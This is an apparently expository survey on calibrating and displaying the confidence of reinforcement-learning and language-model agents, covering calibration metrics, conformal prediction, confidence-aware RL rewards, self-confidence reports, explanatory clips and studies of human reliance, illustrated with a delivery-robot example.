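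An ECE of 0.09 is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it appears. Small groups rarely match their expected rate exactly, so even a perfectly calibrated robot would average an ECE of about 0.05 on 100 runs divided this way. The top group provides the strongest evidence of miscalibration. If its predicted 90% success rate were accurate, 40 or fewer deliveries in 50 runs would happen only about 2.5% of the time. Very high confidence takes many more runs to check. A robot whose true success rate is 97% will complete 100 runs without a crash about one time in twenty, so a perfect record over 100 runs doesn't establish a 99% success rate.

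ECE also does not account for the consequences of errors. The bottom group contributes almost as much to ECE as the top group, but its error would not change the robot's route, because the robot should avoid the yard at both 50% and 30%. The top group's error would change the route, because 80% is below the 85% that makes the yard worthwhile.

### Good percentages and good rankings

The robot delivered 67 of the 100 parcels. If it had reported 67% confidence before every run, its ECE on these runs would have been zero, but the forecasts would not have helped a supervisor decide which runs to watch. A supervisor therefore also needs forecasts that discriminate, meaning that successful runs tend to get higher confidence than failed ones.

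AUROC, the score used for success predictors, is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. The test has 67 successes and 33 failures, which make 2,211 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 1,214 of them, and 673 are ties, so the AUROC is (1,214 + 336.5) / 2,211, or about 0.70, compared with 0.5 for a constant forecast.

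AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it suits a supervisor who can watch only one of ten robots and wants to know which one to watch. It doesn't help the supervisor decide whether a crossing clears the 85% threshold.

The Brier score takes both qualities into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. A delivery at 90% confidence adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a crash at 90% adds 0.81. The robot's average is 0.198, against 0.221 for a constant 67%. The score splits exactly into three parts:

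Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate term

0.198 = 0.013 − 0.036 + 0.221

The calibration term differs from the ECE because it squares the gaps. The base-rate term is the score of a forecast that always predicts the base rate. The robot beats that forecast because it separates good runs from bad well enough to outweigh its overconfidence.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true chance is 80%, stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, and stating 90% gives a worse score of 0.17. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if stating the true probability always gives a better expected result than stating any other.

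### Correcting the figures

The simplest correction replaces each stated level with the success rate observed for it, so 90% becomes 80%, 70% stays the same and 50% becomes 30%. With more varied forecasts, engineers usually fit a curve. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never goes down. These methods normally keep the forecasts in the same order, apart from creating ties, so they can correct the percentages without making the robot any better at recognising a dangerous run.

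The corrected ECE is exactly zero on the original 100 runs because the corrections were computed from those same runs. Only a new set of runs can show whether the correction works. The Brier score falls from 0.198 to 0.185 on the original runs, and that improvement also needs to be checked on new runs.

*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of building this correction into a deep RL agent. Its agents learn a model of how the environment behaves and use it to choose actions. After each round of experience, the procedure splits the data in two, trains the model on one part and fits a correction on the other. The agent then plans with the corrected model and collects new data for the next round.

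In one test, an agent ordered perishable goods for a shop, with demand taken from the sales records of an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. A neural network forecast demand for the next five days, and the agent lost a point for every unit that spoiled and every unit of demand it could not meet. The uncorrected agent ordered too little. Its waste came to 1.0% of the units shipped and its unmet demand to 5.4%. Correcting the forecasts raised waste to 2.2% but cut unmet demand to 2.8%, and the total loss fell about 18%, from 20,506 to 16,793 points. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the corrected agent came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 time steps, with half the experience the leading method needed.

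A third set of experiments hints that recalibration helps when the data don't fit the algorithm's assumptions. Malik and colleagues used a standard algorithm that assumes a linear relationship between what the agent observes and the reward it gets. Recalibration made no real difference on artificial data that fitted this assumption, but rewards rose on four real datasets that probably didn't fit it, in one case from 208 to 604 out of a possible 1,200. They acknowledge that an agent with poor probabilities can still act well if it ranks its options correctly. All of these results concern the agent's own decisions, since no person saw the probabilities.

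### The policy changes the test

The robot example shows why Malik and colleagues refit the correction after every round. Once the correction lowers the robot's 90% estimate to 80%, no crossing meets the 85% threshold, so the robot always takes the outer path. This is the right choice on the evidence so far, but the robot no longer collects data from the yard, so its estimates will never reflect lighter traffic there if conditions change.

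A change of policy can also make an accurate correction wrong. Suppose the top group's 50 runs included 25 at night, of which 24 ended in a delivery, and 25 during the day, of which 16 did. The corrected figure of 80% is right for that mix. If the depot then moves all its runs to the daytime, the true rate is 64%, even though the yard and the predictor have not changed.

A forecaster's estimates can become miscalibrated when the world changes. An RL agent's estimates can also become miscalibrated as it learns, because each new policy leads to a different mixture of situations. Malik and colleagues prove that a calibrated model gives the correct value for a policy, but calibration holds for a particular mixture of situations, and a planner constantly searches for policies that would change that mixture. It therefore makes sense to repeat the calibration test after each substantial update and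 to keep separate records for conditions that matter, such as night and day.

### From single steps to a whole run

An agent may report its confidence in each step instead of the whole run. If the steps are independent, errors build up as they did in the robot's simulated crossings. An agent with a 99% chance of success at each step has about a 61% chance of getting through 50 steps. Someone who sees "99%" at every step could easily expect the whole run to be much more likely to succeed.

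Steps are rarely independent, though, and when they aren't, calibrated estimates for each step do not determine the chance that the whole run succeeds. Lin and colleagues prove this with the example of a single coin flip. Suppose an agent has two steps, and both succeed only if the coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so an estimate of 50% for each is calibrated. Multiplying the estimates gives 25%, but the run succeeds 50% of the time. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the estimates are still calibrated and their product is still 25%, but the run always fails.

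For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With two 90% steps and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.81 + 0.045 = 85.5%. For longer runs, the exact method is to multiply together each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. There is soon too little data to estimate these chances, because the estimate for each step can use only runs with no earlier failure.

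Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out chores in up to 50 steps. They counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would get that far without an error, and 62% did. For all 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%. These predictions were too low because correct steps tended to cluster in the same runs.

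Multiplying an agent's *stated* confidences can err in the other direction. In a second experiment, a language model answered chains of four questions, and the ECE for single answers was 0.16 to 0.20. When Lin and colleagues multiplied the confidences to predict whether all four answers would be right, the ECE rose to 0.36 to 0.53. In the one condition where they found correlated errors, overconfidence in the single answers explained nearly all of the excess.

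These products also assume that one failed step ruins the run, which is false for an agent that can recover from a mistake. It is usually better to have the agent forecast the outcome of the whole run and compare that forecast with what happened.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction leaves the predictor unchanged and puts a range around each prediction, with a guarantee about how often the range will contain the true value.

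Suppose the robot predicts how much of its battery a crossing will use. The engineers record the size of the error on 99 new crossings and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is one percentage point and the next prediction is 4% of the battery, they report a range of 3% to 5%. Ranges made this way contain the true value at least 90% of the time even if the predictor is poor, but a poor predictor's ranges will be wide.

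The guarantee is an average over all crossings. If 80% of crossings are dry and 20% are wet, ranges that are right on every dry crossing and only half of the wet ones meet the 90% target. On a rainy day, a supervisor would be relying on ranges that are wrong about half the time.

The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means that the old crossings and the new one were equally likely to have come in any order. Complete runs by a robot with a fixed policy in a stable depot may come close to this. Steps within a run do not, because each depends on the ones before it. Updating the policy also breaks exchangeability, because the new runs differ from the old ones. For this reason, Lin and colleagues list conformal guarantees for whole runs as an open problem. They say progress would mean coverage guarantees that hold under stated assumptions about how the steps depend on each other.

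### Language-model agents late in a run

Lin and colleagues also had language-model agents forecast their own success at every step. These were existing models prompted to act as agents, without RL training on the test tasks. In the first test, Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, looked up articles to answer 300 questions, with at most six steps per question. Before each step, it stated the probability that its final answer would be right.

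Over all 954 forecasts, the ECE was 0.125, not much worse than the robot's. But this average combined two opposite errors. At the first step, the model's stated confidence was about 49%, while 66% of all runs succeeded, so it was about 17 points too low. Longer searches were less likely to succeed, but the model's confidence hardly reflected this. At the sixth step it was still about 45%, which was 32 points too high, because only 13% of the 15 runs still going succeeded.

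Correcting all the forecasts with a single curve reduced the ECE to 0.028 but barely reduced the overconfidence late in a run, because most forecasts come from early steps. Someone who looked only at the overall ECE would think the problem was solved. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the signed gap separately for each stage of a run.

More capable models aren't necessarily better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% of the same questions correctly, compared with 66% for the older model, but its ECE was 0.248 and it was overconfident at every step.

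The late errors were larger in ALFWorld, where runs are longer. Over the last ten steps, the stated chance of success was 42 points too high for Qwen3.5-9B and 83 points too high for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama agent's AUROC was 0.29, so its confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed. Recalibration brought its ECE almost to zero by turning nearly every forecast into the same low number, which is useless for telling which runs will succeed. A simple formula that used only the number of steps taken so far had an AUROC of 0.77. On the question-answering task, the older Qwen model's stated confidence ranked runs slightly better than the step count did, though the difference could have been due to chance. It would be sensible to compare any confidence report with a step counter before showing it to a supervisor.

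The wording of the prompt also affects an agent's confidence estimates. In *Uncertainty in Action*, Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested three language-model agents on 30 tasks in the video game Minecraft, from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond. When they simply asked GPT-4V for a confidence level, it had an ECE of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.69. Asking it to plan first and then assess each action lowered the ECE to 0.15, while asking it to reason step by step raised the AUROC to 0.83. Two models specialised for Minecraft also improved, but their lowest ECEs with these prompts were 0.34 and 0.26.

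Thirty tasks is a small sample for estimating calibration. The reported confidence was also an average of the scores for single steps over five attempts at a task, so it can hide a step that is very likely to fail. If nine steps each have a 99% chance of success and the tenth has 10%, the average is about 90%, but the chance of completing all ten is about 9% if the steps are independent. Yu and colleagues show that better prompts can improve the scores, but not that a supervisor could read the average score as the chance that the task will succeed.

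### What RL training does to calibration

RL training can push a conventional agent's value estimates upward, but language models have a different problem. Developers now often train them with RL on questions that a program can grade, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this encourages guessing when the model is uncertain. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, regardless of the model's stated confidence.

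*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked the effect in Qwen3-8B during this kind of training. The model's average confidence rose, and its calibration error on a set of competition mathematics problems increased from 0.312 to 0.362 (on a measure other than ECE), even though its reasoning became more accurate.

The effect seems to depend on which tools the model can use. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured a small model's stated confidence in its wrong answers. On one set of factual questions, it averaged 88% with no tools and 95% after RL training with a search tool. On a set of competition mathematics problems, RL training with a tool for running code lowered it from 97% to 87%, which is still much too high for wrong answers. The researchers suggest that a search nearly always returns something, which the model may mistake for support, whereas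 faulty code often produces an error message. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

One remedy is to make calibration part of the reward. For example, the reward can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence, as in the Brier score. If the model has a chance *p* of being right and states *p* as its confidence, its expected reward is *p*². On a hard question where *p* is 20%, this is only 0.04. A wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0, so the model gains little by trying to answer correctly.

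When Xuan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter search agent with this reward, its ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.091 as it became much better at recognising its failures. But it improved partly because it failed more often, with accuracy falling from 43% to 22%.

The alternative reward guarantees at least 1 point for a correct answer and at most 0 for a wrong one, with the adjustments for confidence added on top. If the two adjustments have a weight of 1, an honest model's expected reward is *p* + *p*², or 0.24 on the same hard question. Accuracy rose slightly, to 45.5%, and the ECE fell to 0.303. On a set of questions unlike those the agent had trained on, the ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.192. An ECE of 0.3 is still more than three times the robot's. The experiments also covered only models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on questions with short, checkable answers.

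*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also finds that the details of the reward matter. It compares schemes in which the reward for a right or wrong answer depends on the stated confidence. Some schemes favour overconfidence and others underconfidence, and the trained models tended to become overconfident or underconfident accordingly. Training can also stall if a model starts out giving nearly the same confidence every time, because RL can only reinforce outputs that the model sometimes produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first teaching the model to use a wider range of confidence levels, based on its own sampled answers. RL training after this step gave better calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

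## Showing uncertainty so that people understand the agent

A calibrated estimate helps a supervisor only if she understands it. An engineer has to choose how and when to show the estimate, and depending on that choice, the same estimate can give the supervisor quite different ideas of what the robot will do.

### Five displays of the same hundred runs

Suppose pallets block part of the yard today and the robot has to drive around them. A safe crossing takes 30 steps instead of 10, so it returns 100 − 30 = 70. Before leaving the loading bay, the robot simulates 100 crossings. It delivers the parcel in 80 of them. In the other 20, it hits a forklift at a blind corner after 10 steps, which returns −110.

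The simplest display is a single number, such as "80% likely to deliver". The supervisor can read it in a second and compare it with the level she requires, but it doesn't show how serious a failure would be or where it would happen. A verbal label such as "good" is just as quick to read, but two supervisors may take it to mean different probabilities, and someone has to decide which probabilities it covers.

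A chart of the simulated returns would have a tall bar at 70 and a short one at −110. It would show the supervisor that the robot either delivers or crashes, and that no run returns anything close to the mean of 34.

On a map of the yard, the blind corner would be bright red, because all 20 crashes happen there. This is probably the most useful display for someone who can act on the problem, for example by holding the forklifts for a minute or steering the robot around that corner. A second map could mark where the robot's models disagree.

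The last option is to show selected moments, such as a video clip of the robot at the blind corner. Viewers don't need to be good with numbers to understand clips, but clips take time to watch. They also give a poor sense of how often events happen, because one crash in four clips looks like a 25% crash rate whatever the real rate is.

The best way to show uncertainty depends partly on when it is shown. Israelsen distinguishes assessments made before, during and after a task. Before a run, a dispatcher can use one to decide whether to send the robot. During the run, new information such as a closed road may call for a new assessment, and afterwards the results can show whether the hardware or software needs an upgrade. The supervisor might have time for a chart before the run and a video after it, but while the robot is moving she needs something she can read at a glance. The estimate also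 has to be updated during the run. No simulated crash happens after the blind corner, so once the robot has passed it, an "80%" left on the screen from the loading bay would be far too low.

### Five factors behind a confidence report

Israelsen's five factors of self-confidence come from Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), a scheme for producing self-confidence reports. FaMSeC is mainly for agents whose task is described as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of the possible situations and actions, the rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. RL also uses Markov decision processes, but FaMSeC's worked examples are about planners.

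The person assessing the agent first sets a competency standard, which is the result she would consider acceptable. FaMSeC then scores each factor.

| Factor | Question | What would lower it at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the system turn the user's wishes into the right task and reward? | A vague spoken instruction |
| Model and data validity | Is the agent's model close enough to the real world? | Rain, if the model covers only dry concrete |
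| Solver quality | Did the agent's method find a good enough policy for this task? | Too little computing time for planning |
| Expected outcome | Will that policy lead to acceptable results? | More forklifts, or a stricter deadline |
| Past experience | How did the agent do on similar tasks before? | No earlier runs in this yard |

*Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* suggests that the factors could also be combined into one total score. This would simplify the display, but the supervisor would no longer see which factor was low, and the remedies differ. More computing time might fix a poor plan, but it wouldn't help if the problem were a yard full of forklifts.

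Israelsen illustrates the difference with a truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. In one example, the truck followed the best possible policy, but in 10,000 simulated runs the gang caught it slightly more often than it arrived, so its outcome score was negative. The problem was the road network, and no better plan existed, but a supervisor who saw the score could easily blame the planner.

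To score solver quality, Israelsen compares the returns from the agent's policy with those from a trusted reference method. One possible measure is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Suppose the robot's plan delivers in 80% of crossings and a slower, more thorough planner would deliver in 90%, with the same two possible returns. The distance is then

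√(1 − √(0.8 × 0.9) − √(0.2 × 0.1)) ≈ 0.10

The score would also be 0.10 if the robot's plan were the better one, so it needs extra information about which distribution is preferable. Running the slow, trusted planner every time would defeat the purpose of having a fast one. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) explain in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* that a separate model therefore learns from earlier tasks to predict how well the trusted planner would do.

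### From simulated returns to a label

The expected-outcome factor, called outcome assessment in FaMSeC, most resembles an ordinary confidence report. Showing the supervisor the expected return of 34 instead would hide the crashes, and, as Israelsen points out, its units mean little to an outsider. If the engineers multiplied every reward by ten, the robot would behave identically, but the screen would show 340.

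Outcome assessment instead compares each simulated return with a threshold, the lowest return that the user would accept. The upper partial moment, *U*, is the average amount by which runs exceed the threshold, counting runs below it as zero. The lower partial moment, *L*, is the average shortfall, counting runs above it as zero. Israelsen turns their ratio into a score between −1 and 1:

score = 2 / (1 + e^(−*k* log(*U*/*L*))) − 1

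The setting *k* controls how sharply the score changes around zero. With *k* = 1, the formula simplifies to

score = (*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*)

At the depot, with a threshold of 0, 80% of runs exceed the threshold by 70 and 20% fall short by 110:

*U* = 0.8 × 70 = 56

*L* = 0.2 × 110 = 22

score = (56 − 22) / (56 + 22) ≈ 0.44

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) divided this scale into five labeled ranges for an experiment on trust and reliance. Their simulated robot planned its route with the same rewards as the depot's robot, ran 100 simulations before each task and used a threshold of 0. A score of 0.44 falls in the "good" range, so a person working with a green robot would read "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal".

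With returns of 70 and −110, each label covers a range of delivery chances.

| Label | Score | Chance of a safe crossing today |
|---|---|---|
| Very bad | Below −0.75 | Below 18% |
| Bad | −0.75 to −0.25 | 18% to 49% |
| Fair | −0.25 to 0.25 | 49% to 72% |
| Good | 0.25 to 0.75 | 72% to 92% |
| Very good | Above 0.75 | Above 92% |

The label "good" covers a wide range of scores, and the outer path is the better choice throughout that range. Because of the pallets, the yard is better only if the chance of a safe crossing is above 94%. The outer path always returns 60, which gives it a score of 1 and the label "very good". A supervisor who saw both labels would choose correctly, but one who saw only "good" for the yard might well let the robot cross it. The label describes the margin over a threshold, and the threshold used here, 0, is easy to beat. If she would accept nothing below 50, *U*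 drops to 16, *L* rises to 32, and the same 100 runs score −0.33, which is "bad". She therefore learns little from a label unless she also knows the threshold.

Conlon and colleagues told participants that "fair" meant an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations. Under Israelsen's formula, a score of 0 instead means that gains and losses balance on average. Suppose the robot exceeds a threshold of 34 by 36 in 80% of runs and falls short of it by 144 in the other 20%. *U* and *L* are then both 28.8, so the score is 0 even though the robot meets the standard four times out of five. For tasks where only success or failure matters, Israelsen recommends the Omega ratio, which is the chance of meeting the threshold divided by the chance of missing it. Here it would be 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, or 0.6 on the scale from −1 to 1.

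Jobs with very different prospects can also have the same score. A job with a one-in-five chance of returning 280 and a four-in-five chance of returning −27.5 has the same *U* and *L* as today's yard, so it would also be rated "good", even though it usually fails. Israelsen acknowledges this limitation and suggests, among other remedies, calculating the score at a range of thresholds. The score also depends on *k*: raising *k* from 1 to 3 increases the yard's score from 0.44 to 0.89, or "very good", with no change in the robot or the yard.

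The shorter formula in Conlon and colleagues' paper seems to contain a mistake. It lacks the logarithm and averages the returns instead of their distances from the threshold. At a threshold of 0, the lower part becomes −22, the ratio becomes 56 / −22 = −2.55, and the score is 2 / (1 + e^(−2.55)) − 1 ≈ 0.85, so the yard would be labelled "very good". A robot that crashed on every run would score 0, or "fair", and no robot could score below 0. Since the scale includes "bad" and "very bad", the mistake was probably made in writing up the method. For anyone reusing the labels, Israelsen's formula is the better way to calculate them.

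Even with the correct formula, any errors in the robot's simulations carry over into the result. The factor for model validity should detect these errors, but Israelsen leaves its calculation to future work.

### Choosing moments to show

Videos avoid the need to explain a score, but a supervisor cannot watch every run. Several researchers have therefore used the agent's estimates to choose which moments to show.

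One approach is to look for critical states, situations in which one action is worth much more than the others. At the loading bay today, the outer path is worth 60 and the yard 34, a difference of 26. If the robot reaches the blind corner and sees a forklift coming, waiting one step is worth 79, while driving on is worth −101 because it takes a step and ends in a crash. The difference is 180, so a program looking for critical states would pick the corner.

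*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) describes a study in which Huang and colleagues (2018) tested this idea with the video game Pong. People saw critical states from two agents, one of which had trained for much longer. They then said whether they trusted each agent and whether they would take control in a series of new situations. Seeing the critical states led to a level of trust that suited the agents' performance.

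A critical state is one where the choice of action matters, not necessarily one where the agent is unsure. The robot may be certain that it should wait for the forklift. The method also relies on accurate Q-values. If the robot has never driven on wet concrete, it may assign similar values to braking early and braking late, and the program will skip the moment before a skid as unimportant.

Sequeira and Gervasio look for a wider range of moments, which they call interestingness elements. They get them from records that an RL agent can keep while it trains and runs:

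- Frequent and infrequent situations come from counting how often the agent visited each one.
- Certain and uncertain situations come from how evenly the agent spread its choices over the available actions.
- Minima and maxima are situations that the agent values no more, or no less, than any situation it could reach next.
- Sequences are the agent's most likely paths from a minimum to a maximum, such as from a near miss to a delivery.

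Sequeira and Gervasio use entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1, to measure how evenly an agent spreads its choices. With four possible actions, always choosing the same one gives 0, splitting evenly between two gives 0.5, and choosing all four equally often gives 1. The score measures randomness in the policy, which can come from software settings as well as from ignorance. Sequeira and Gervasio count actions from training as well as testing, so a junction where the robot once experimented a lot can still count as uncertain after it has learned what to do there. They see this as an advantage because it picks out situations that were hard to learn, but it would be a drawback for a supervisor who wants to know where the robot is unsure now.

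Visit counts don't depend on whether the agent's Q-values are correct, so clips of rarely visited situations can show where the agent lacks experience even when its Q-values don't. However, clips can't show situations the agent has never encountered.

### What clips taught people about three agents

Sequeira and Gervasio tested their clips with Frogger, a video game in which the player guides frogs across a busy road and then over a river by jumping on floating logs. They trained three RL agents. The first played well and reached level 4.6 on average. The second could see cars from very far away, which made it so cautious that it mostly lost lives by running out of moves. It reached level 2 on average. The third received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, compared with 200 for the others. It did not jump on the logs and never got past level 1.

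The researchers compared 11 kinds of video summary, analysing answers from 77 of the 82 people they recruited online. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds, chosen for one element or for two opposite ones. Each person saw six kinds, with all three agents side by side, and believed that the players were human. People then judged where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

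Clips of uncertain moments helped people understand one agent but misled them about another. The researchers scored answers by how far they differed from the agent's record, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no match. Answers about where the overcautious agent spent its time scored 0.04 after clips of uncertain moments and 0.70 after clips of certain ones. Answers about where the best agent needed practice scored 0.29 after clips of uncertain moments and 0.02 after clips of certain ones. The second result makes sense because someone who sees only an agent's uncertain moments is likely to think it struggles more than it does.

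For the best agent, showing people both certain and uncertain moments worked better than showing only one kind. When people judged whether this agent needed help, their error, on a different measure that also runs from 0 to 1, was 0.41 after certain moments, 0.37 after uncertain moments and 0.04 after a mixture. However, error was also 0.04 after a mixture of frequent and infrequent moments, so the benefit may have come from variety and have little to do with uncertainty. The experiment had no group that watched randomly chosen clips or no clips at all, so it doesn't show whether any of these ways of choosing clips is better than simply watching the agent for twenty seconds.

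The agent that avoided the river is the most interesting of the three because its fault was a badly chosen reward. No summary led to accurate answers about where it needed practice, with differences between 0.44 and 0.80. The scoring may be part of the reason. Sequeira and Gervasio took deaths in each region as the correct answer, and this agent never died in the river because it never went in. A viewer who noticed that it didn't jump and answered that it needed practice on the river would have been marked wrong, though that answer seems sensible.

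The errors of about 0.99 for this agent's general ability are even less informative. The agent ended every test game on level 1 with all three lives lost, so its results did not vary. Under the researchers' measure, almost any variation in people's answers then counts as a near-total mismatch. These results cannot show whether clips help people notice a bad reward.

### Predicting how an agent will play

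Predicting what an agent will do next is harder than judging its general ability, and it is closer to a supervisor's job. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) tested both acceptance and prediction with agents that had learned to play Amidar. In this arcade game, the player collects points by moving along the lines of a board while avoiding enemies.

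Their agent seemed to hide from enemies and wait for them to pass, but when the researchers removed one enemy, which should have made the game easier, the agent played much worse on average. It had apparently learned to use the enemies' positions as cues for its own moves. People who watched only normal games could easily credit it with a strategy it did not have.

The researchers built a display around two measures. One was the gap between the return the agent's network predicted and the return the agent then got. The other was the distance between the current situation and the nearest one in the training data. They measured this distance between features in the network's second-to-last layer, because comparing raw pixels would poorly reflect how similar two game boards were. A graph showed both measures as the game went on. The display also included a written interpretation and a set of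 "what if" scenes, in which the researchers moved the player or altered the board. A scene had a green border if the agent would have scored more than 75% of its usual average and a red one if it would have scored less.

The first measure has a serious practical problem because the computer has to play the game to the end and then go back to calculate it. Druce and colleagues could do this with a game, but at the depot it would mean waiting to see whether the robot crashed before reporting how much to trust it. They suggest using the error accumulated so far instead, but they had not yet tried this.

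Eighteen people took part, some with the full display and some with a plain view of the game. They watched three agents in 12 video sequences each, filled in questionnaires, then looked at 36 still images and predicted how the agents would perform. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.32 with the display and 2.6 without it, and average acceptance was 4.02 with it and 2.67 without it. Only the difference in acceptance was statistically significant, although the paper's abstract claims that the difference in trust (*p* = 0.058) was too. Predictions were only slightly better with the display, a result the researchers call inconclusive.

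Even the result for acceptance is hard to interpret. Participants were asked whether the user interface would be useful for understanding how the agent would perform in different conditions, and those who had seen only the game had little reason to agree. Their lower ratings may be a fair assessment of a plain screen, and only weak evidence of how willing they were to accept the agent.

The study also does not isolate the effect of uncertainty. The group with the display got two measures related to uncertainty, a written interpretation, and examples of the agent in altered games. Its training lasted about 15 minutes, compared with less than five for the other group. Any of these differences might have changed people's answers. The study also had too few people to detect a modest improvement in prediction.

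A cleaner experiment would give two groups the same video, training and instructions, but show only one of them a calibrated percentage. A third group could see the same percentages shuffled among the runs, to check whether people benefit from the information or merely like having a number. Everyone would predict the outcomes of new runs, and the researchers could score those predictions the same way as the robot's forecasts.

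### Percentages compared with other explanations

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to isolating the effect of a percentage, but did not use an RL agent. They randomly assigned 286 people to eight groups. A virtual assistant helped everyone answer multiple-choice questions about imaginary people, and its suggestions were wrong on five of the 14 main questions. One group saw a probability for each possible answer and another saw no explanation. The other six saw explanations such as similar past cases, a flow chart, or a sentence about what would have to change for a different answer to be most likely. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand.

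People rated how well they understood the explanations and the assistant's reasoning on a 30-item questionnaire with a maximum score of 210. Probabilities scored lowest, with an average of 145, significantly below each of the other explanation types. The sentence about a different answer scored highest, with an average of 177. The group with no explanation averaged 158.

This is weaker evidence against percentages than it seems. The questionnaire included statements such as "I understood the agent's reasoning" and asked whether people could repeat the assistant's steps. A probability describes neither, so people were right to rate it low. The supervisor at the depot may not care how the robot chose the yard if she can find out how likely it is to get across.

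The comparison between people who saw probabilities and people who saw no explanation matters more for reliance. Silva and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the conditions in trust, accuracy or how often people followed the assistant's advice. However, they wrote the explanations for wrong suggestions to support those suggestions, and a table of probabilities that favours a wrong answer gives people little help in spotting the mistake. The study therefore shows that adding percentages to an assistant's advice doesn't automatically improve people's decisions, but it doesn't test percentages that reliably fall when the assistant is likely to be wrong.

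Presentation may have mattered too. One group read a sentence giving the percentage of experts who had chosen an answer. The sentence contained less information than the table of probabilities, but its average rating was 166, significantly higher than the table's 145. Silva and colleagues take this as support for simple language. But the sentence also credited the figures to experts, and people may have found that more meaningful than a score from a machine.

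The effect was larger when the report was directly relevant to the decision. Israelsen and Ahmed summarise a 2019 experiment in which 255 people supervised the simulated doughnut truck, each deciding whether to send it on each of 40 deliveries. Reports on expected outcome, solver quality or both had a strong positive effect on people's total scores, a weaker one on the trust they reported, and almost no effect on how long they took to decide. This experiment isolates the effect of self-assessment much better than the Amidar study does, because the reports were what differed between groups. However, the truck used a planner rather than a learned policy, and people could score well without understanding what made a delivery risky, by sending the truck whenever the label was positive.

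### Understanding without uncertainty

People can also learn about an agent from explanations that contain no measure of uncertainty. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson and colleagues tested two such explanations with 124 people, using an RL agent that played a simple strategy game. Saliency maps highlighted the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent, and reward bars split its predicted return into different types of reward. Each person saw one kind, both or neither. Only those who saw both described the agent's behaviour significantly better than those who saw neither.

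Reward bars might be especially useful at the depot. They could show that the robot's estimate for the yard includes a large expected gain for the delivery, a small penalty for steps and a loss for possible crashes. If the depot manager expected a penalty for making forklift drivers brake, she would notice that it was missing, which she could not learn from a percentage.

But people can know what an agent is trying to do without knowing when it will fail. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), by Huber and colleagues, generates altered images that show how a situation would have to change for an agent to choose a different action. In their user study, these images helped people work out which strategies the agents followed, but did not help them match their trust to the agents' abilities. Similarly, a supervisor might learn from such images that the robot waits whenever it sees a forklift, but not how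 often it fails to see one at the blind corner.

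## Testing whether people rely on the agent when they should

A supervisor can understand the robot well and still let it continue on runs where they should step in. In the Frogger and Amidar studies, people judged agents and predicted their results, but they never had to decide whether to let an agent continue. A test of reliance has to give people that choice, then compare their decisions with what the agent would have done.

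### Counting both kinds of mistake

In its 100 test runs, the robot delivered 40 of 50 parcels when its stated confidence was 90%, 21 of 30 at 70% and 6 of 20 at 50%. Suppose a supervisor sees the stated confidence before each run and either lets the robot drive itself or drives it by remote control. The table shows how many mistakes she would make under each of four rules.

| Supervisor's rule | Over-reliance: leaves a run that fails | Under-reliance: takes over a run that would have succeeded | Total |
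|---|---|---|---|
| Never take over | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Take over at 50% | 19 | 6 | 25 |
| Take over at 50% and 70% | 10 | 27 | 37 |
| Always take over | 0 | 67 | 67 |

Experimenters need to count over-reliance and under-reliance separately, because the total number of mistakes can be misleading. A supervisor who takes over at both 50% and 70% makes more mistakes than one who never takes over, but if she drives safely, she prevents 23 of the 33 crashes. If one crash is as bad as ten needless takeovers, and each needless takeover counts as one point, her mistakes score 127, compared with 196 for someone who takes over only at 50% and 330 for someone who never does.

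A trust questionnaire would not show whether people take over at the right times. A supervisor who never takes over may well trust the robot most, but she lets every crash happen. A display that made everyone trust the robot more on every run would reduce needless takeovers but lead to more crashes. Higher trust is an improvement only if people trusted the robot too little before, or if the increase is limited to the runs the robot can handle.

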